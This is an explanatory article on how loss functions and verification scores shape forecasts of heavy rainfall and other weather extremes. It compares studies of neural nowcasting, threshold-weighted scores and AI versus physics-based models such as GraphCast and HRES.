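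HRES+ is HRES corrected by a network trained on the Indian loss, so it should show how much HRES gains from being adjusted to that loss. The correction lowered the Indian loss by only 0.5% at one day and 1.7% at three days, but it lowered MSE by 3.6% and 13.4%. We would expect the opposite from a network trained on the Indian loss. One possible explanation is that Narula and colleagues computed the loss on the normalised scale of the network's last layer, which produces values between 0 and 1. The loss's asymmetry would have been reversed on that scale, but they do not report the unit. In the 2024 version, a similar correction removed 30% of the gap between NCEP and the rainfall network at one day and 46% at three days, so correction can make a large difference. Whether to recalibrate physics-based forecasts before scoring them is also a question for the global AI models.

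The table doesn't compare the same network trained on MSE and on the peak-biased loss, which would be the most useful comparison. Narula and colleagues trained both versions, but they show the MSE result only as curves for one season in Mumbai and Ahmedabad. On a day when Ahmedabad got about 130 mm of rain, the MSE-trained version predicts far too little, and the version trained on the peak-biased loss comes closer. Without both losses for both versions, readers can't check the statement that peak-biased models do better "in both average error and peak detection". To learn what the training loss contributes, one has to look at experiments that hold the network and the data fixed.

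### When each model wins on its own measure

Cao and colleagues ran such an experiment, training two types of network on 5,088 recorded storms and testing them on another 1,872. The networks took an hour of radar maps of the liquid water in the clouds, a stand-in for rain, and forecast the next hour. The team trained them on MSE, on MSE with larger weights for heavy rain, and on a "probability-matching" loss of its own.

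The new loss adds a second term to MSE. It sorts the forecast pixels and the observed pixels by amount, then takes the MSE between the two sorted lists, so location doesn't affect this term. Suppose the five days in the first section were five pixels of one map. The late forecast has exactly the right amounts in the wrong places, so its second term is zero. Plain MSE ranks this forecast last, but with the weight of 10 that Cao and colleagues chose for the second term, its total loss is the lowest at 2,190, compared with about 6,480 for the smooth forecast and 14,190 for the dry one.

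The results follow the theory closely:

- The network that trained on MSE had the lowest RMSE. Probability matching was slightly worse, and the weighted loss was worst.
- For heavy rain, the weighted loss gave the highest detection rate and the most false alarms, and MSE the lowest and the fewest. Probability matching fell between them on both.
- The weighted loss produced heavy rain too often and MSE too rarely. Probability matching came closest to the observed frequency.

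The critical success index is hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms), and higher is better. For heavy rain, the weighted and probability-matching losses scored only slightly higher than MSE on this index, so most of the change in detection came from forecasting heavy rain more often. Cao and colleagues chose the weight of 10 based on its critical success index and frequency bias, so the good frequency bias partly results from that tuning. They found the same pattern with a third network that forecast rain for the next 12 hours.

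### When a different loss improves the average error too

The Dutch experiment in *Beyond MSE* gave a less clear-cut result. Van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon trained one network design on radar maps of the Netherlands to forecast the next 60 minutes of rain from the previous 90. They kept only cases in which rain covered at least half of the final map, which left 5,734 for training and 1,557 for testing. They trained one version with MSE, one with MAE, and one with pinball losses for the 50%, 90% and 95% quantiles together. The last three columns of the table below are for rainfall rates of at least 20 mm per hour.

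| Forecast | MSE | MAE | Detection rate | False alarm ratio | Critical success index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on MSE | 0.0151 | 0.0424 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.039 |
| Trained on MAE | 0.0161 | 0.0348 | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.036 |
| Median, from quantile training | 0.0138 | 0.0345 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.060 |
| 90% quantile | – | – | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.107 |
| 95% quantile | – | – | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.096 |

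As expected, the 90% map catches more heavy events than the median map, nearly four times as many. Its false alarm ratio is somewhat higher, and it forecasts heavy rain about twice as often as it occurs.

Surprisingly, the median map's MSE is 8.6% lower than that of the network trained on MSE. Given the same information, forecasting the median instead of the mean cannot lower expected MSE. So either quantile training must have produced a network that extracts more information about the next hour from its inputs, or MSE training must have failed to reach the lowest error the design could achieve. Van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon favour the first explanation, that learning the upper quantiles improves the part of the network that all three maps share.

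The comparison was a little uneven, though, because the researchers chose the weights of the upper quantiles by the median map's MSE on validation data, and the other two versions had no such setting to adjust. They also trained each version five times and tested only the run that did best on the validation data, without reporting how much the runs differed. The 8.6% gain may well be real, but one experiment of this kind isn't enough to establish it.

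Hunt found a similar gain with the Tweedie loss that had helped in the Beijing test. The Tweedie family, which also includes squared error and the Poisson score, is consistent for the mean, so replacing one of these losses with another should leave the ideal forecast unchanged and affect only how well a network learns it. Hunt trained the same nowcasting network for the Kolkata area once with RMSE and once with the Tweedie loss. On wet pixels, the Tweedie version's MAE was about 2% lower for the first half-hour and about 16% lower for the fourth. The gap grew because each forecast served as input to the next. The Tweedie version also identified more of the dry pixels correctly, so it didn't improve on wet pixels by predicting rain everywhere.

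*TaiJi* (2026), which describes a system that combines AI and physics-based global forecasts, argues that models trained on MAE should forecast even weaker heavy rain than models trained on MSE, because MAE rewards the median. Its developers trained the system on absolute error and then fine-tuned it on a loss designed for heavy rain, which substantially improved the heavy-rain forecasts at all but the shortest lead time. The Dutch results only partly support the argument about MAE, since the MAE version caught slightly fewer events than the MSE version at 20 mm per hour but more at 10 mm per hour (11% against 7%).

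### The best RMSE and the fewest heavy events

An experiment in Japan shows how far the two kinds of measure can diverge. Iwase and Takenawa (2026), in *Improvements to the post-processing of weather forecasts using machine learning*, corrected the Japan Meteorological Agency's physics-based forecasts of three-hour rainfall at 18 sites, up to 39 hours ahead. They used LightGBM, a method that adds up many small decision trees, and trained it on data from 2019 to 2021. One version minimised MSE, and the other minimised a Tweedie loss with weights that grow with the observed rain, up to 10. They also compared both versions with the agency's own corrected forecast. In the table, every column except RMSE refers to totals of at least 15 mm in 2023.

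| Forecast | RMSE (mm) | Detection rate | False alarm ratio | Critical success index | Frequency bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based model | 2.76 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.190 | 1.00 |
| Agency's corrected forecast | 2.73 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.210 | 1.05 |
| Trees trained on MSE | 2.34 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.125 | 0.28 |
| Trees trained on weighted Tweedie loss | – | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.188 | 0.72 |

The MSE version has by far the lowest RMSE but correctly predicts less than half as many heavy events as the uncorrected model. Anyone choosing by RMSE would have replaced the agency's forecast with one that predicts heavy rainfall about a quarter as often as it occurs.

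The weighted Tweedie loss recovered most of the lost detections but also produced more false alarms. It did even better at 10 mm, where its critical success index was 0.252, just above the agency's 0.249. The weights probably caused much of the shift, because they raise the optimal forecast above the mean and a Tweedie loss alone does not. Iwase and Takenawa say only that the combination did better than either part alone in early tests at a few sites.

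They give no RMSE for this version, so its effect on average error is unknown. They also tuned its settings separately for each site on a score built from the critical success index and the frequency bias, and then reported those same measures. They tested it on a new year, but they did no comparable tuning for the version trained on MSE. The tuned version's benefit varied a great deal from place to place. In Saitama, near Tokyo, the detection rate for 10 mm rose from 0.15 to 0.50, well above the agency's 0.32. In Kamikawa, in the north, it rose only from 0.03 to 0.05, compared with 0.28 for the agency's forecast.

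### Raising the forecasts after training

A forecaster can also adjust the same trade-off without changing the loss. *Improving prediction of heavy rainfall in the Mediterranean with Neural Networks* (2025) compares three losses for networks that predict the probability of heavy rain and trigger a warning when it passes a threshold. Two of the losses balance the rare heavy cases against the many ordinary ones, and the third is cross-entropy, the standard loss for probabilities. With a well-chosen threshold, the network trained on cross-entropy matched the other two in detection rate and in the Peirce score, which is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. For warnings of this kind, lowering the threshold after training can achieve much of what a balanced loss does during training.

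Sagna and colleagues did something similar with rainfall amounts in West Africa. They did not compare training losses, but they cite González-Abad and Gutiérrez, who compared several over Spain. The loss with local rarity weights worked best there for heavy rain, though models trained with it still underestimated the largest extremes. Sagna and colleagues' own maps had too little heavy rain, so they corrected them with quantile mapping, which replaces each forecast amount with the observed amount of the same rank in past data. This correction changes only the amounts and adds no information about which days will be wet.

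Mapping removed the main network's dry bias of 0.85 mm a day. At 40 mm a day, it raised the detection rate from 0.20 to 0.35, but it also raised the false alarm ratio from 0.53 to 0.72. The critical success index at that threshold improved slightly, from 0.162 to 0.186. RMSE rose from 8.61 to 9.96 mm, about the same as the 9.94 mm for climatology, which had no hits at 40 mm.

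## Can a score stress heavy rain without rewarding false alarms?

In most of these experiments, changes that helped a model catch more heavy rain also produced more false alarms. Someone who cares mainly about floods might use an outcome-weighted score, which judges forecasters only on the days when heavy rain fell. Case studies of famous storms use the same approach, and Loveday and Hertneky (2025) warn in *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* that this approach tempts forecasters to exaggerate.

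### Scoring only the heavy days

Suppose the ten-day example, with 60 mm on one day and none on the other nine, also includes an alarmist who forecasts 60 mm every day. On the wet day alone, the alarmist has a squared error of zero, compared with 100 for the sharp forecaster, 2,916 for the smooth one and 3,600 for the dry one. The alarmist's nine false alarms don't affect the score because it leaves out the dry days.

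Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. Biegert and colleagues note that under an outcome-weighted squared error, the optimal forecast is the average rainfall on the days that exceed the threshold, however rare those days are. If tomorrow has a 10% chance of 60 mm, or even a one-in-a-thousand chance, and no chance of any other amount above 50 mm, a forecaster scored only on days with more than 50 mm should forecast 60 mm.

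A peak-biased loss penalizes false alarms, but only lightly. Under the Indian loss the alarmist scores 54.0, the worst of the four, and the dry forecaster is second worst at 46.5. The optimal forecast also still depends on the probability of a storm. Balanced MSE is closer to outcome weighting. If the ten amounts were hourly rates, the alarmist would score 3,240 with the Hong Kong weights, behind the sharp forecaster (800) but well ahead of the smooth forecaster (8,780) and the dry one (10,800).

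The dilemma also affects forecasts that give a full distribution. Lerch and colleagues repeated their simulation with such forecasts. Over all cases, the informed forecaster had a CRPS of 0.46 and the extremist 2.05. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scored better, with 0.79 against the informed forecaster's 0.96. This reversal occurs only when the outcome is hard to predict. When the informed forecaster could foresee most of the variation, it scored better even on the extremes.

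They found a stranger result in real forecasts of US inflation. On the roughly 10% of quarters with the highest inflation, all four of their models seemed better at forecasting a year ahead than at forecasting the current quarter. The simplest model, for instance, had a CRPS of 0.157 at a horizon of four quarters and 0.214 at a horizon of one.

Choosing the days by some other rule doesn't help much. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines an agency with two systems for hourly rain, A and B. The team behind B knows A's forecast before it issues its own. The agency wants to compare squared errors in heavy rain, with a limit of 20 mm, and each rule for choosing the hours invites a different trick:

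- If it scores hours when at least 20 mm fell, B's team should forecast the average of the amounts above 20 mm, however unlikely they are.
- If it scores hours when either forecast reached 20 mm, B's team can raise a lower forecast to 20 whenever it expects that figure to beat A's, so that the hour counts.
- If it also includes hours when the rain reached 20 mm, B's team can use the same trick, and otherwise forecast 19.9. The hour then counts only if heavy rain falls.
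- If it scores hours when A forecast at least 20 mm, B's team can do nothing, but A's team can avoid the comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9.

Lerch and colleagues see no problem with grouping days by the forecast, and it is a sound way to check calibration, for example by measuring how much rain followed forecasts of 60 mm. The tricks arise when an agency uses such a group to choose between two systems. The agency can avoid them by scoring every day and building the emphasis on heavy rain into the score itself.

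### Splitting the squared error

Taggart does this for forecasts of the mean. In the general formula given earlier, each score consistent for the mean comes from a convex function φ, and φ(*t*) = *t*² gives the squared error. Choose a threshold *a* and split *t*² into two functions:

- an upper one, which is 0 up to *a* and (*t* − *a*)² beyond it;
- a lower one, which is *t*² up to *a* and the straight line 2*at* − *a*² beyond it.

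They add up to *t*² everywhere, so the two scores they produce add up to the squared error. Both functions are convex, so each score is consistent for the mean. Where φ is a straight line, the score is zero if both the forecast and the rain lie on that stretch. The upper score therefore ignores days when both stay below *a*. On other days it equals

- (*x* − *y*)² for a hit;
- (*y* − *a*)² for a miss;
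- (*x* − *y*)² − (*a* − *y*)² for a false alarm.

Here are some cases with a threshold of 50 mm.

| Forecast (mm) | Rain (mm) | Squared error | Lower part | Upper part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| 60 | 40 | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| 0 | 60 | 3,600 | 3,500 | 100 |
| 60 | 0 | 3,600 | 2,500 | 1,100 |
| 70 | 60 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The upper part is meant to stress extremes, but its penalty is 300 for forecasting 60 mm when 40 mm fell and only 100 for forecasting 40 mm when 60 mm fell. Forecasting 60 mm on a dry day is penalized 11 times as heavily as forecasting no rain when 60 mm fell. This asymmetry makes the double penalty much worse. A forecaster who predicts a 60 mm storm for the wrong day gets a total penalty of 1,200, which is twelve times the penalty for predicting no storm, compared with only twice under plain MSE.

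The split can still show differences between forecasts that the total MSE does not. Taggart simulated 10,000 cases in which one system had small errors below a value of 10 and large ones above it, while the other had errors of the same typical size throughout. Their MSEs were 4.14 and 4.02, too close to tell the systems apart. The lower parts were 0.61 and 2.65, and the upper parts were 3.53 and 1.36, so each system was clearly better on one side of the threshold. Loveday and Hertneky describe a similar result with real temperature forecasts. MSE showed no significant difference between meteorologists and automated guidance, but a threshold-weighted MSE showed that the meteorologists were better at forecasting extremes.

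### Is the threefold charge a fault?

The town with flood pumps helps explain the penalty. Squared error is twice the town's regret added up over all pumping costs θ, and the upper part includes only costs above 50 mm. For these two forecasts, the relevant costs run from 50 to 60 mm. If the town doesn't pump and 60 mm falls, its regret is 60 − θ, which averages 5 mm over that range. If it pumps because 60 mm was forecast and only 40 mm falls, its regret is θ − 40, which averages 15 mm.

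A high θ therefore describes a town where pumping is expensive, which gives it good reason to avoid false alarms. A town with cheap pumps has a low θ and suffers more from misses. The lower part of the split, which penalizes the miss by 300 and the false alarm by 100, reflects its interests. For forecasts of the mean, "above 50 mm" refers to the cost of protection, which is easy to overlook because the phrase sounds like it refers to floods.

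The false-alarm penalty is also needed to stop forecasters from exaggerating. Suppose there is a 90% chance of 60 mm and a 10% chance of 40 mm, so the mean is 58 mm. The expected upper score, where lower is better, is 26 for a forecast of 58 and 30 for a forecast of 60. If the penalty for forecasting 60 when 40 falls were 200 instead of 300, a forecast of 60 would have an expected score of 20, and the forecaster would do better to exaggerate. With the other penalties unchanged, 300 is the lowest penalty that removes this incentive whatever the chance of 60 mm.

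So the threefold penalty follows from asking for the mean. Biegert and colleagues suggest the same explanation, and add that the ratio "should not be interpreted as an economic cost ratio". They accept that the score may not suit users who lose more from a missed hazard than from a false alarm. That seems right. The arithmetic is sound, but a flood service that is more concerned about misses should not ask for the mean.

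Taggart's method also works for expectiles. With τ = 0.75, the miss and the false alarm in the example each receive a penalty of 75. With τ = 0.9, the penalty is 90 for the miss and 30 for the false alarm. The emphasis on misses then comes from the quantity forecasters are asked to predict, and they know in advance to report a figure above the mean.

### Medians and quantiles

The threshold-weighted versions of absolute error and the pinball loss are simpler. Raise the forecast and the rain to the threshold if they are below it, then compute the usual loss. For absolute error this gives

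|max(*x*, *a*) − max(*y*, *a*)|,

which is consistent for the median. With a threshold of 50 mm, forecasting 40 when 60 fell costs 10, and so does the reverse. For the 90% quantile, the pinball loss charges 9 for the miss and 1 for the false alarm.

The next table applies these scores to the ten-day example. The quantile is 80%, and the threshold is 30 mm because only the alarmist ever forecasts more than 50 mm. The best scores are in bold.

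| Average score above 30 mm | Smooth | Sharp | Dry | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (squared error) | **90** | 330 | **90** | 2,430 |
| Median (absolute error) | **3.0** | 5.0 | **3.0** | 27.0 |
| 80% quantile (pinball loss) | 2.4 | **1.6** | 2.4 | 5.4 |

All three scores rank the alarmist last, but an outcome-weighted score would not. They disagree about the sharp forecaster, who forecasts 50 mm on days when the 80% quantile is 60 mm. That forecast is close to the quantile but far too high as a mean or median. A threshold weight does not remove this disagreement.

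Taggart found a similar dependence in real forecasts of daily rain at Sydney's Observatory Hill from July 2018 to June 2020. The weight rose gradually from zero at 35.8 mm, exceeded about 12 times a year, to one at 42.2 mm, exceeded about six times a year. In heavy rain, one of the Australian weather bureau's two systems was better at forecasting the mean and the 90% quantile one and two days ahead, but worse at forecasting the 25% quantile one day ahead.

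### The threshold-weighted CRPS

For a forecast of the whole distribution, the usual choice is the threshold-weighted CRPS:

∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² *w*(*z*) d*z*.

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that no more than *z* mm will fall, and 1{*y* ≤ *z*} is 1 if no more than *z* mm fell and 0 otherwise. The score squares the difference between the two at every amount *z*, multiplies it by the weight *w*(*z*), and adds up the results. With a weight of 1 everywhere, it is the ordinary CRPS. To stress heavy rain, one can set the weight to 1 above 50 mm and 0 below. The score remains proper because the weight depends on *z* and not on the rain that fell. Multiplying the CRPS by a weight for the observed rain would bring back the forecaster's dilemma.

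The earlier example day has a 60% chance of no rain, a 30% chance of 10 mm and a 10% chance of 60 mm, so the true value of *F* between 50 and 60 mm is 0.9. A forecaster who reports these chances scores 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 if 60 mm falls and 0.1² × 10 = 0.1 if less falls. The table compares this forecast with others that give the storm a different chance.

| Stated chance of 60 mm | Score if 60 mm falls | Score if 0 or 10 mm falls | Expected score |
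|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 9.025 | 0.025 | 0.925 |
| 10% | 8.1 | 0.1 | **0.900** |
| 20% | 6.4 | 0.4 | 1.000 |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 9.000 |

Forecasting the true chance of a storm gives the lowest, and so best, expected score. Forecasting double that chance gives the same expected score as forecasting no chance at all, and forecasting a certain storm gives an expected score ten times that of the honest forecast.

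*Weighted scoringRules* (Allen, 2023) gives an equivalent method that is convenient for ensembles. It replaces any forecast or observed amount below 50 mm with 50 mm, then computes the ordinary CRPS. For a forecast of a single amount, this equals the threshold-weighted absolute error above.

In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, this score restored the correct order, with 0.018 for the informed forecaster and 0.575 for the extremist. For US inflation, it also removed the absurd advantage of year-ahead forecasts. But a third simulated forecaster, who knew only the long-run distribution, scored 0.019, almost the same as the informed one. The ordinary CRPS separated those two much more clearly, with 0.46 for the informed forecaster and 0.57 for the other.

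Allen also describes a proper score that uses only the heavy days. It first restricts each forecast distribution to amounts above the threshold. This removes the reward for exaggerating the chance of a storm, but also any reward for getting that chance right. In the three-outcome example, a stated chance of one in a thousand would score as well as one of 90%. A stated chance of zero would leave the score undefined.

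The threshold-weighted CRPS does not remove the double penalty for single forecasts. If a model puts a 60 mm storm in the box next to the right one, it scores 10 for the miss and 10 for the false alarm, while a model with no storm scores only 10 in total. Loveday and Hertneky address this by treating all the forecasts around a rain gauge as equally likely. Suppose every box has a gauge and each neighbourhood is three boxes by three. The misplaced storm then counts as a one-in-nine chance at nine gauges, and its total falls to 8.9, less than the 10 for no storm. But a perfectly placed storm also scores 8.9, so placing it correctly brings no advantage.

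*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) proposes recalibrating single forecasts before scoring them. In the ten-day example, the sharp forecaster's 50 mm would become a one-in-three chance of 60 mm, and its average score for amounts above 30 mm would be 2.0. The other three never vary their forecasts, so each would be assigned a one-in-ten chance every day and score 2.7. This rewards the sharp forecaster for knowing more, but it also gives the alarmist the same score as the dry forecaster. The method measures what someone could learn from the forecasts after correcting them, but a person who acted on the alarmist's raw figures would not have that correction.

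### What the threshold leaves out

With a threshold of 50 mm, forecasts of 0 and 49 mm always receive the same upper score. This matters on most days for forecasts of the mean. If the only possible amounts are 0 and 60 mm, the mean exceeds 50 mm only when the chance of a storm exceeds 83%. At any lower chance, all forecasts from 0 to 50 mm score equally well. A weight that rises smoothly and never reaches zero avoids such ties. Taggart gives examples, as do Lerch and colleagues. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the smooth weight also separated the informed forecaster from the one with only long-run knowledge somewhat better, 0.053 against 0.062.

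Buchweitz and colleagues prove that if the weight is a positive power of the rainfall amount, the threshold-weighted CRPS penalises shifting a correct distribution up more than shifting it down by the same distance. For example, if the forecast is a single number, the weight equals the amount in millimetres and 50 mm fell, the penalty is 550 for a forecast of 60 mm and 450 for a forecast of 40 mm. They also prove that only a weight of zero everywhere makes the score treat both opposite shifts and opposite errors of spread equally.

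The choice of threshold can also change the ranking. Allen points out that changing the weight may reverse the order of two imperfect forecasts, even though both versions of the score are proper. Loveday and Hertneky used the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of six-hour rainfall at each station, and call the exact choice somewhat subjective. Because many stations lack long records, they took these percentiles from ERA5, so the thresholds may differ from those based on gauge data.

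High thresholds also need long records. If no day in the record exceeds the threshold, a forecaster who always states a zero chance scores better than one who honestly states a 1% chance. Lerch and colleagues found this effect in simulations with 100 observations. As the threshold rose, significance tests increasingly favoured the forecast with the lighter tail, even when the heavier tail was correct.

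Weighted scores were expected to be better at detecting differences in the extremes, but the advantage was small and inconsistent. This is partly because, in theory, if one of two forecast distributions is the true one, the most powerful test compares the probabilities they gave to all the observations, including the ordinary ones. Allen accepts that weighted scores may detect fewer differences, but considers the differences they do detect easier to interpret. That is useful for a flood service, provided it also reports the unweighted score.

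### The far tail

The extreme value index describes how quickly the probability of ever larger rainfall amounts falls. It is higher for heavier tails, and engineers use it to extrapolate to floods larger than any on record. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that no score is strictly consistent for this index, meaning that no score makes the true index the only optimal report.

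If two distributions with indices of 0.1 and 0.3 are mixed, the heavier-tailed one dominates the far tail however small its share, so the mixture has an index of 0.3. A suitable score would therefore have to favour reporting 0.3 for every mixture, and 0.1 only when the heavier-tailed distribution is absent. But a report's expected score under a mixture is the weighted average of its expected scores under the two distributions. The advantage of reporting 0.3 therefore rises in a straight line from negative to positive as the heavier-tailed share grows from 0 to 1. At some mixture in between, the two reports tie, which contradicts the requirement that the score favour 0.3 for every mixture.

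The problem remains when forecasters give whole distributions. Brehmer and Strokorb show that for any proper score, weighted or not, a forecaster can add a heavier tail to the true distribution while raising the expected score by as little as they like. If a forecaster in the three-outcome example wrongly adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of 500 mm and shrinks the other chances to make room, the expected threshold-weighted CRPS rises by 0.05%, from 0.9 to 0.90045. That error would matter a great deal to someone designing a dam, but no one could detect it from a realistic record of scores.

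The limitation is less severe for daily forecasts. Brehmer and Strokorb note that the index is usually only a step towards estimating a quantity such as a high quantile, and a score can assess forecasts of a high quantile directly.

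## How do AI and physics-based models rank under different scores for extremes?

Loveday and Hertneky used the threshold-weighted CRPS to compare forecasts of real rain from GraphCast and the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), a US physics-based model. GraphCast's grid points are roughly 28 km apart, while HRRR's are 3 km apart, close enough to represent individual storms. The ranking depended on whether the score gave extra weight to heavy rain and on how large an area around each rain gauge counted as the forecast.

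### Rain at US gauges

They took one run of each model for every day from 1 January 2022 to 30 August 2024, or 973 runs per model, and scored six-hour rainfall totals up to 48 hours ahead. The period starts in 2022 because GraphCast's developers had tuned it on data up to 2021. The observations came from weather-station gauges across the contiguous United States. ERA5 is too dry there, and GraphCast was trained on ERA5, so scoring against ERA5 could have hidden a shared bias.

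Loveday and Hertneky first compared single grid values with the gauges. They then used neighbourhood verification, which treats all the grid values in a rectangle around a gauge as equally likely, much as a meteorologist looks at the surrounding map to judge the chance of a downpour. For a fair comparison, the rectangles should cover the same area for each model. One GraphCast value covers about as much ground as 63 HRRR values, and nine cover about as much as 567.

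| What counts as the forecast | CRPS (all amounts) | Threshold-weighted CRPS (above the 99th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 value from each model | HRRR better for 24 hours, then mixed | GraphCast better at all lead times |
| 63 HRRR values, 1 GraphCast value | HRRR better at all lead times | HRRR better at short lead times only |
| 567 HRRR values, 9 GraphCast values | HRRR better at all lead times | HRRR better at short lead times only |

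With the threshold at the 99.9th percentile, HRRR had a significant lead only at six hours, and only in the largest neighbourhood.

Part of HRRR's advantage in the middle row comes from having 63 values, which form a distribution that can represent uncertainty. The other model has a single value, so its CRPS is just its absolute error. The last row is a fairer comparison because both models supply a distribution, although nine values still describe a distribution more crudely than 567 do.

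### Why the more realistic peaks can lose

HRRR's six-hour totals have almost the same distribution as the gauge readings, whereas GraphCast forecasts heavy amounts far too rarely. GraphCast's coarser grid explains only part of this difference. When Loveday and Hertneky averaged HRRR's forecasts over areas the size of a GraphCast grid cell, the heavy amounts decreased but stayed well above GraphCast's.

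A model that forecasts storms at a realistic rate raises many false alarms unless it places the storms precisely. Suppose every storm exceeds the threshold by 10 mm, and a model forecasts storms as often as they occur. If it puts 50 of 100 storms over the right gauge, it has 50 misses and 50 false alarms, for a total score of 1,000. A model that never forecasts a storm has 100 misses and the same total. The realistic model therefore has to detect more than 50% of storms to score better. In the Japanese experiment, the physics-based model forecast heavy three-hour totals as often as they occurred but detected only 32% of them.

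The plain CRPS hides this problem because it mostly reflects small amounts, which are far more common. HRRR's forecasts six hours ahead did better at every threshold below about 5 mm, for every neighbourhood size.

Using a neighbourhood of forecast values helps because it turns a misplaced storm into a probability. Suppose a quarter of the HRRR values around a gauge show the storm, and the gauge's true chance of getting it is also 25%. If chance decides which of those values lies at the gauge, the expected score of that single value is 3.75. This is worse than the 2.5 for forecasting no storm, since lower scores are better. Using all the values as a 25% chance gives 1.875, the best of the three. In the real data, enlarging the neighbourhood also improved HRRR's score for heavy rain more than GraphCast's.

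Loveday and Hertneky suggest that HRRR's lead in the first hours may come from the radar data it takes in at the start of each run, but they did not test this.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Biegert and colleagues studied record heat, cold and wind, not rain. Their results still matter here because they kept the forecasts and observations fixed and changed only the score.

They compared HRES with three AI models: GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora. All four started from the same ECMWF estimates of the current weather and were scored against later estimates of the same kind. The comparison covered 708 start times in 2022, lead times of one to ten days, and all land outside Antarctica. A value counted as a record if it went beyond every ERA5 value for that place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017.

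The rankings for records differed sharply:

- Under an outcome-weighted MSE, which covers only the observed records, HRES generally came first at all lead times.
- Under the threshold-weighted MSE, HRES fell behind all three AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora generally came first.
- Under a threshold-weighted "potential" CRPS, which recalibrates each model before scoring it, HRES led at short lead times but not consistently after that.

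The next table combines all lead times. Its last two columns give the shares of each model's threshold-weighted MSE that come from misses and false alarms. The rest comes from hits.

| Record | Model | Frequency bias | Detection rate | False alarm ratio | Error from misses (%) | Error from false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 1.52 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 7 | 86 |
| Heat | Pangu-Weather | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 60 | 31 |
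| Heat | GraphCast | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 28 | 59 |
| Heat | Aurora | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 58 | 19 |
| Cold | HRES | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 19 | 65 |
| Cold | Pangu-Weather | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 82 | 9 |
| Cold | GraphCast | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 40 | 35 |
| Cold | Aurora | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 57 | 10 |
| Wind | HRES | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 15 | 77 |
| Wind | Pangu-Weather | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 68 | 28 |
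| Wind | GraphCast | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 59 | 33 |
| Wind | Aurora | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 82 | 6 |

HRES forecast heat records about 50% too often and the other two kinds of record at nearly the right rate. The AI models forecast all three kinds too rarely. Scoring only the observed records leaves out false alarms, which make up most of HRES's threshold-weighted error. The threshold-weighted MSE includes them, and it penalizes a false alarm three times as much as the miss you get by swapping the forecast and observed values (see the previous section).

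Neither ranking is much help in judging which model would give the best warnings. The critical success index, which counts misses and false alarms equally, can be calculated from the detection rates and false alarm ratios above. It is 0.27 for HRES and 0.24 for Aurora on heat records, 0.36 and 0.32 on cold records, and 0.23 and 0.09 on wind records. HRES has the highest value of the four models for all three types of record. Pangu-Weather detected only 4% of wind records and 18% of heat records, yet at longer lead times it often had a lower threshold-weighted MSE than HRES. A service that bases its warnings on raw forecasts would seem to have little reason to prefer Pangu-Weather.

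The ranking also depends on the region. Including the oceans and Antarctica lowers HRES's frequency bias for heat records from 1.52 to 0.36, so HRES forecasts too few records instead of too many. Aurora then beats HRES on heat records even under the outcome-weighted MSE. But false alarms still produce 60% of HRES's threshold-weighted error for heat.

### Two studies that disagree

Two earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about forecasts of extremes in 2020. *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?* (Olivetti and Messori, 2024) found that GraphCast had smaller errors than HRES on the most extreme 5% of temperatures and winds at most lead times. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found that HRES had smaller errors than the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and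 FuXi on record heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times.

The two studies' results more likely differ because of how rare their extremes were than because of the forecaster's dilemma. Both studies measured errors only where an extreme had occurred, so both gave the same advantage to models that forecast extremes often. For their global comparison, Olivetti and Messori pooled all values worldwide and took the top 5%, so an ordinary summer afternoon in a desert could count as a heat extreme. Zhang and colleagues counted only values outside the range recorded for that place and month over 39 years.

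A small calculation shows why this could reverse the ranking. Suppose the weather follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An AI-like forecaster predicts the mean outcome given its information, and its forecasts have a correlation of 0.93 with the outcome. An HRES-like forecaster's predictions have a correlation of only 0.90 but vary as much as the weather does.

| Cases scored | MSE, AI-like | MSE, HRES-like |
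|---|---|---|
| All | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Highest 5% | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Outcomes 3.5 standard deviations above average | 0.34 | 0.31 |

The AI-like forecaster has better information throughout, but it scores worse once the outcome is more than about three standard deviations from the average. Its forecasts lean towards the average, and this hurts its score more as events become more extreme.

The studies also differ in other ways, so rarity is a plausible but unproven explanation. Olivetti and Messori compared all models with ERA5 on a 1.5-degree grid, about 165 km at the equator, which averages away much of HRES's fine detail. Zhang and colleagues used a 0.25-degree grid. In their main comparison, they checked the AI models against ERA5 but checked HRES against ECMWF's own analysis. HRES still beat the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather when they checked all three against that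 analysis.

Zhang and colleagues knew about the forecaster's dilemma, so they added a test that counts false alarms. They raised or lowered all of a model's forecasts by a multiple of their standard deviation, and for each multiple computed the detection rate and the share of record forecasts that came true. At any given detection rate, that share was higher for HRES than for the AI models. This is better evidence for HRES than its small errors on observed records, because raising all the AI forecasts did not eliminate its advantage.

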